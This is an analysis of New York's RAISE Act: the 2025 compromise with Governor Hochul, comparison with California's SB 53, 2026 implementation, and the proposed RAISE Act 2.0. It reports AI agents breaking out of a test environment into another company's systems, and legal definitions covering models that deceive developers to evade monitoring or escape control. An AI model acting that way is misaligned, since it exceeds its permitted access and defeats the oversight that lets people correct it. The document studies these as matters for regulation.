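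Hochul, Gounardes and Bores negotiated the final terms in the last week, ending the deadlock. The sponsors accepted California's text as the base and won a handful of changes to it. Gounardes later told the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on that base and that the sponsors could not persuade the office otherwise. Hochul signed the June bill on Friday, December 19, on the understanding that the Legislature would replace it.

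Gounardes introduced the replacement, Senate Bill S8828, on January 8, 2026. The Assembly passed it on March 11, it went to Hochul on March 20, and she signed it on March 27 as Chapter 96, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists the law as Article 44-B of the General Business Law, effective January 1, 2027.

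The June text was to take effect on March 19, so New York technically had a deployment ban for eight days. In January, Gounardes's communications director, Billy Richling, had said that if legislators missed March 19, they were "not doing our jobs correctly."

### What changed

The middle column below relies on journalists' accounts of Hochul's draft, except for the harm threshold, which comes from SB 53. The last column follows the New York State Senate's text of S8828.

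| Provision | June bill | Hochul's draft | Agreed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as the draft |
| Deployment ban | Yes, for "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No | No |
| Harm threshold | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same as the draft |
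| Safety plan | Describes "reasonable" protections, and testing "in detail" | Describes how the developer "approaches" listed topics | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" them |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Learning of a safety incident, or having reason to believe one has occurred | A confirmed critical safety incident | Confirming a critical safety incident, or having reason to believe one has occurred |
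| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight office | None; reports go to the attorney general and the homeland security division | No new office reported | New office in DFS |

Some summaries from December mix provisions from these columns. Davis Wright Tremaine's lists the new fines alongside the old $100 million threshold and includes an annual independent audit that legislators had dropped before the June vote. City & State and Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* place the new office in a "Department of Finance", but the law places it in the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks' cybersecurity.

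Press accounts disagree on whether Hochul's draft kept the duty to report incidents. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* cites a person familiar with the talks who said the requirement to report security incidents was gone. City & State, which had a draft, and Dayen both reported a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. The Axios article also notes that SB 53, the draft's model, requires incident reports. So the draft almost certainly kept the duty, and Axios' source may have meant that many security incidents would no longer count.

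The June bill gave a developer 72 hours to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if the theft was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the law agreed in December 2025, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Richling said that Gounardes's office had written the June provision to close this same loophole in California's law.

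The San Francisco Public Press and Lapowsky describe the new rule as mostly or entirely limited to reports after harm. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer must report this even if nobody has been hurt, so the sponsors' 72-hour deadline could provide an early warning in such cases.

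The new definition of disaster lowers the threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. It also covers a model that evades its developer's or user's control, which the June definition of critical harm did not list separately. In other respects the new definition is narrower. All the harm must come from a single incident, only a short list of crimes that a model might commit on its own counts, and lawful federal activity is excluded.

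The agreed law drops the clause on models distilled from larger ones. One of Lapowsky's sources said that this "let China off the hook", because the clause was aimed at companies like the Chinese developer DeepSeek. That slightly overstates the change, since even the June bill would have covered DeepSeek only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

The agreed law cuts the June bill's maximum fines by 90% and drops its provision for injunctions, which could have kept a model off the market. Its fines are for such things as missing reports, false statements and broken safety plans. The law creates no new liability for cyberattacks or other destructive events that developers' systems enable, although Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) says that developers will be liable for them.

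California's text also added duties to the June bill. Developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, and the largest must send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models in-house. The June bill covered in-house use but didn't require regular reports on it.

### A developer with no revenue

Under the June bill, a startup that has spent $300 million on computing to train one frontier model would be a large developer even if it had not yet sold anything, because its spending exceeds $100 million. It would need a safety plan before deploying the model, could not deploy it if the risk was unreasonable, and would face a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation.

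Under the agreed law, the same startup is only a frontier developer, unless it has affiliates whose revenue takes the total above $500 million. It needs no safety plan and does not have to publish any risk assessments. Three duties still reach it:

- It must publish a basic report when it releases the model, covering such things as the release date, intended uses and a way to contact the company.
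- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
- It must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

But the section on fines covers only large frontier developers, so the article sets no penalty if the startup ignores all three. SB 53 has the same gap. Rapid growth would not immediately change the startup's position, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that first passed $500 million in 2027 would take on the full duties in 2028.

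The revenue test was probably Gounardes's second-biggest concession, after the deployment ban. A model's danger does not depend on whether its developer has customers, and AI startups can raise billions of dollars before they have any. An advantage of the test is that a company's accounts are easier to check than its own estimate of what a training run cost.

### Watered down, or the strongest in the country?

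Gounardes told City & State that he and his allies had "passed now the strongest law in the country," but the article quoting him is titled *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*. Both descriptions can be right, because Gounardes was comparing the law with California's and City & State was comparing it with the bill that passed in June.

His claim holds up fairly well when the law is compared with SB 53. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to trigger it. Fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. A developer that wants to send its in-house risk summaries less often needs the DFS office's agreement, whereas in California it can set its own reasonable schedule. Even the change from "approaches" to "handles", with "in detail" added, could matter. The attorney general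 can seek a fine for a safety plan that does not comply, and a vague plan would be easier to defend under California's wording.

The office may turn out to be the biggest difference. It can write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements. Developers fund it through fees, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes were in neither California's law nor earlier versions of the bill. Berman and Oberfield thought New York's law did not go substantively further than SB 53, but that underrates the office's power to make rules. Still, it is hard to see how the office could use that power to bring back the deployment ban.

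Gounardes's claim that New York's law is the "strongest" has one clear weakness. California's law protects employees who report dangers, but New York's does not. This omission is serious because an employee may be the first to notice that a company is ignoring its own safety plan.

"Watered down" is an accurate description of the rewrite compared with the June bill. It removed the ban, the injunctions, the coverage of companies without revenue and most early warnings. Gounardes's press release on the day of the signing mentioned none of these changes. It said that the law "increases fines to $3 million" for repeat violations, which is an increase over California's fines but not over those in his own bill.

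Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". The two laws define frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident the same way and list the same ten topics for a safety plan, so a company could write one plan for both states if it included the detail New York requires. OpenAI's Chris Lehane also called the pairing of the two states "a big step in the right direction", though he still preferred a federal law.

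Bores said that the deal had moved New York "beyond SB 53" and proved that California's law was not the ceiling. The deal did go further than SB 53, but by much less than the sponsors had wanted. Gounardes was more candid in his January interview with the San Francisco Public Press than he had been in December. He acknowledged that lobbying had undercut many of his accomplishments, and said that he was "happy where we ended" but intended to try later to fix what Hochul's office had refused to change.

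## The amended law and Gounardes's second bill in 2026

The amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and New York spent the autumn of 2026 setting up the offices that will run it. On September 21, Hochul announced the first full-time hire at DIGIT, the new office in DFS (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who also teaches at Fordham. On November 10, the governor's office announced that large developers could start registering through an online portal (SUNY, *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute*, 2026). They have until January 1 to do so.

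A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also enforce state laws on chatbots and on intimate images made with AI. James was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT will handle registration and incident reports and can fine developers for certain disclosure violations and unpaid fees, while James's office will bring the lawsuits.

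James had already asked AI workers in September to report unsafe or illegal practices to her office. Her whistleblower portal accepts anonymous complaints, according to the local news report *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Anonymity partly makes up for the amended law's lack of whistleblower protection, because a company can't easily punish someone it can't identify. But a complaint detailed enough to be useful may reveal who sent it.

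No company has yet had to comply with the law, so its enforcement is untested. The public may be slow to learn how well it works, because developers' reports to DIGIT are confidential and exempt from public records rules, according to PolicyRisk. Outsiders will mostly have to judge the law by published safety plans, reports on new models and any lawsuits.

### What the RAISE Act 2.0 would do

On May 15, 2026, before the first law had taken effect, Gounardes introduced a bill to strengthen it. The bill would make the DFS office set minimum standards for safety plans to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). The amended law leaves those standards to each developer. The bill brings back the word "unreasonable" from the deployment ban but has the office work out the details, which partly answers Hochul's complaint that the June 2025 bill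 was not specific enough. LegiList shows no action on the bill after it went to the Senate's technology committee.

Gounardes's next bill, the RAISE Act 2.0 (Senate Bill S10731), was much more ambitious. He introduced it with Assemblymember Jordan Wright at the end of October. The last column of the table below is based on two press accounts, StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) and BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*.

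| Provision | June 2025 bill | Amended law | RAISE Act 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers that have spent over $1 billion on development in three years |
| Regular review of risk | Yearly review of the safety plan | Summaries of any in-house risk assessments, normally every three months | Risk assessments every 90 days |
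| Reports on automated AI research and computing | None | None | Every three months |
| Early warning | 72 hours, for incidents that show an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours, but mostly after someone has been hurt | 72 hours, for significant increases in risk or in research automation |
| Outside examination | None | None | State-licensed examiners |
| Limits on release | Ban on deployment that creates an unreasonable risk | None | Court orders, which the attorney general can seek |
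| Limits on computing | None | None | DIGIT can impose them |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million a day, then $3 million a day |

The spending test brings back something Gounardes gave up in December 2025. StateScoop describes it as a way to cover well-funded companies that have not yet released a product, which a revenue test can miss. It would still cover fewer startups than the June bill. A startup with no revenue that had spent $300 million on computing, enough to be covered by the June bill, would have to spend much more before the new bill applied. The exact difference is unclear because the June bill counted only computing for final training runs, while "development" could also include salaries and failed experiments.

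The reports on automated research are mostly new. The June bill required developers to test whether a model could help create another frontier model, whereas the new reports would show how far a company is actually using its AI models to speed up the building of their successors. The reports will be hard to compare unless DIGIT chooses a measure. A developer could count the share of code its models write, the share of research tasks they finish or the hours they save, and each would give a different number.

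The proposal for examiners revives the idea of independent audits, which legislators dropped from the first bill before the June 2025 vote. State-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Licensing should help, since the state could presumably reject or remove careless examiners. But as with financial auditors, much would depend on who chooses and pays them.

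The new bill would also let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York. This restores much of the June bill's force, because that bill too relied on the attorney general to go to court. But the June bill's ban also required a developer to hold back a dangerous model even without a lawsuit. Judging by press accounts, the new bill relies on the attorney general to act first. The attorney general would have to learn about the danger in time, so much would depend on the quarterly reports, 72-hour notices and examiners that would inform the state.

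Under the second bill, DIGIT could limit the computing that a developer uses for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. No version of the first bill included such a power. A deployment ban applies only once there is a model to deploy, and by then the developer has spent the money to build it and may be using it for its own research. A limit on computing could take effect months earlier.

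The second bill's daily fines have the same maximums as the fines in the amended law, but they would add up each day a violation continues. After ten days, the maximum would reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, the same caps that Gounardes lost in the talks with Hochul. After a month, both maximums would be three times as high. Daily fines suit a violation that continues, such as an overdue report, but would do less to punish a single false statement that the company corrects the next day.

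### From basic safeguards to the "AI arms race"

Gounardes's language has changed along with his proposals. In December 2025, a press release on the New York State Senate website described RAISE as "a new floor for AI safety" that required "basic safety and security protocols". StateScoop quotes his statement on the new bill, in which he said, "It's time to rein in the AI arms race," and warned that "our very humanity" was at risk.

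Gounardes was already talking about the race in 2025, when his remedy was a legal minimum for all companies. Now he also wants the state to be able to slow them down.

Gounardes has nearly reversed his position on self-regulation. In 2025 he and Bores defended RAISE as a law that let companies write their own safety plans and needed no new regulator. He now says that "we can't trust Big Tech companies to regulate themselves", and his second bill would give a regulator power over how much computing they use. The two positions are not quite contradictory, because a law that holds companies to their own safety plans works only if the plans are good, and he may have lost confidence that they will be.

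Gounardes and Wright argued that recent incidents showed the need for stronger oversight. In StateScoop's article, Ben Snyder, the director of state policy at Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, cited an incident from July 2026. A swarm of autonomous AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine learning platform. He added that every major frontier company had had incidents in which models took actions "they really weren't supposed to".

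The break-in is good evidence that the amended law has a gap. If the law had already been in force, OpenAI might not have had to report it. When nobody is hurt, the law requires a report only in certain cases of a model deceiving its developer, and agents can break out of a test environment without deceiving the developer. The June 2025 bill would have been more likely to require a report, since it listed a model acting on its own as a possible safety incident even if no one was hurt. The new bill's test is whether there was a significant increase in risk. That would probably cover the break-in too, though the developer would be the first to decide what was significant.

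The aftermath supports the case for examiners. Snyder said the outside researchers who investigated had limited access to the company's information and only a few days to work. He wants experts with enough technical background that companies can't run "circles around them". An examiner who already knew the company's systems and had a state license to inspect them would start from a much better position.

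The incident less clearly supports limits on computing. Better containment might have kept the agents in their test environment however much computing OpenAI was using. Snyder argues for the limits because, as AI does more of the research, companies could develop new models faster than they can develop ways to keep them safe. That may well be right, but one break-in is weak evidence either way. The quarterly reports would provide better evidence, which is a reason to read some of them before deciding on the limits.

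Gounardes was already asking for more before the summer's incidents. He said in January that he meant to return to what Hochul's office had refused to change, and he introduced his bill on minimum standards two months before the Hugging Face break-in. But the incidents seem to have made a larger bill easier to argue for. Snyder gave some of the credit to public attention, including a viral thread by a former Anthropic employee that he thought had made the dangers of advanced AI "almost like a kitchen table discussion".

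### Hochul's shift and the likely objections

Hochul's approval would matter as much for this bill as for the first, and she has moved closer to Gounardes's position since 2025. At the September 21 press conference with Gounardes, Bores and James, she said the state was exploring "AI kill switches", which would let a company or the government turn off a model in an emergency. *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) called the event "a significant about-face" for a governor who had watered down the first bill. In November Hochul launched a center at Binghamton University where researchers will independently test advanced models. According to SUNY, she said the stakes were too high "to simply take AI companies at their word", an argument close to Gounardes's own.

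Her remarks about kill switches came about a month before he introduced S10731, so they are not an endorsement of it. A kill switch stops a model that is already causing an emergency, and a law could simply require the company to have one. The computing limits would let a state office intervene in a company's research before anything had gone wrong, a much bigger step for a governor who deleted the deployment ban a year ago.

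Hochul's main argument for that rewrite was that New York and California should have one standard. The same argument counts against much of the new bill, because California's SB 53 has no state-licensed examiners and gives no office power over computing. California may be moving closer to the bill on examiners, at least. StateScoop reported that Governor Newsom ordered officials in September to speed up a new system for independent safety audits of AI models and to explore further requirements for the most advanced developers.

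Several of the industry's objections to the first bill would be stronger against this one. In 2025 opponents complained that nobody could say in advance when a risk was "unreasonable". A developer could now ask when a limit on its computing is "necessary", and a mistake might leave costly equipment idle. The R Street Institute had warned in its letter that New York would in effect regulate developers across the country. That worry was modest when the main duty was to write and publish a plan, but it is serious if an office in New York can limit a training run in another state.

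The limits could also fail at Gounardes's own aim of slowing the race. If DIGIT restricted one developer, its rivals would gain time to catch up or pull ahead. To slow the race, the office would have to restrict all the leading developers at about the same time, including any that could avoid New York. It would also need enough staff to judge when a training run had become too dangerous, and it made its first full-time hire only in September. The $1 billion threshold helps a little, since few companies spend that much.

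BKReader reported that the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee on November 2. If it does not pass by the end of 2026, when New York's two-year legislative term ends, it will lapse, and a legislator would have to reintroduce it in January under a new number. The regular session normally ends in June, which suggests that Gounardes always meant the October text as an opening proposal for 2027. Gounardes's bill will compete with another new bill that would build significantly on the same law, which Clark (2026) described in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*.

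Congress could still override all of these efforts. In June 2026, a coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress to oppose the Great American AI Act, a proposal that would preempt state AI laws. As of mid-November, according to StateScoop, the proposal was a discussion draft that nobody had formally introduced.
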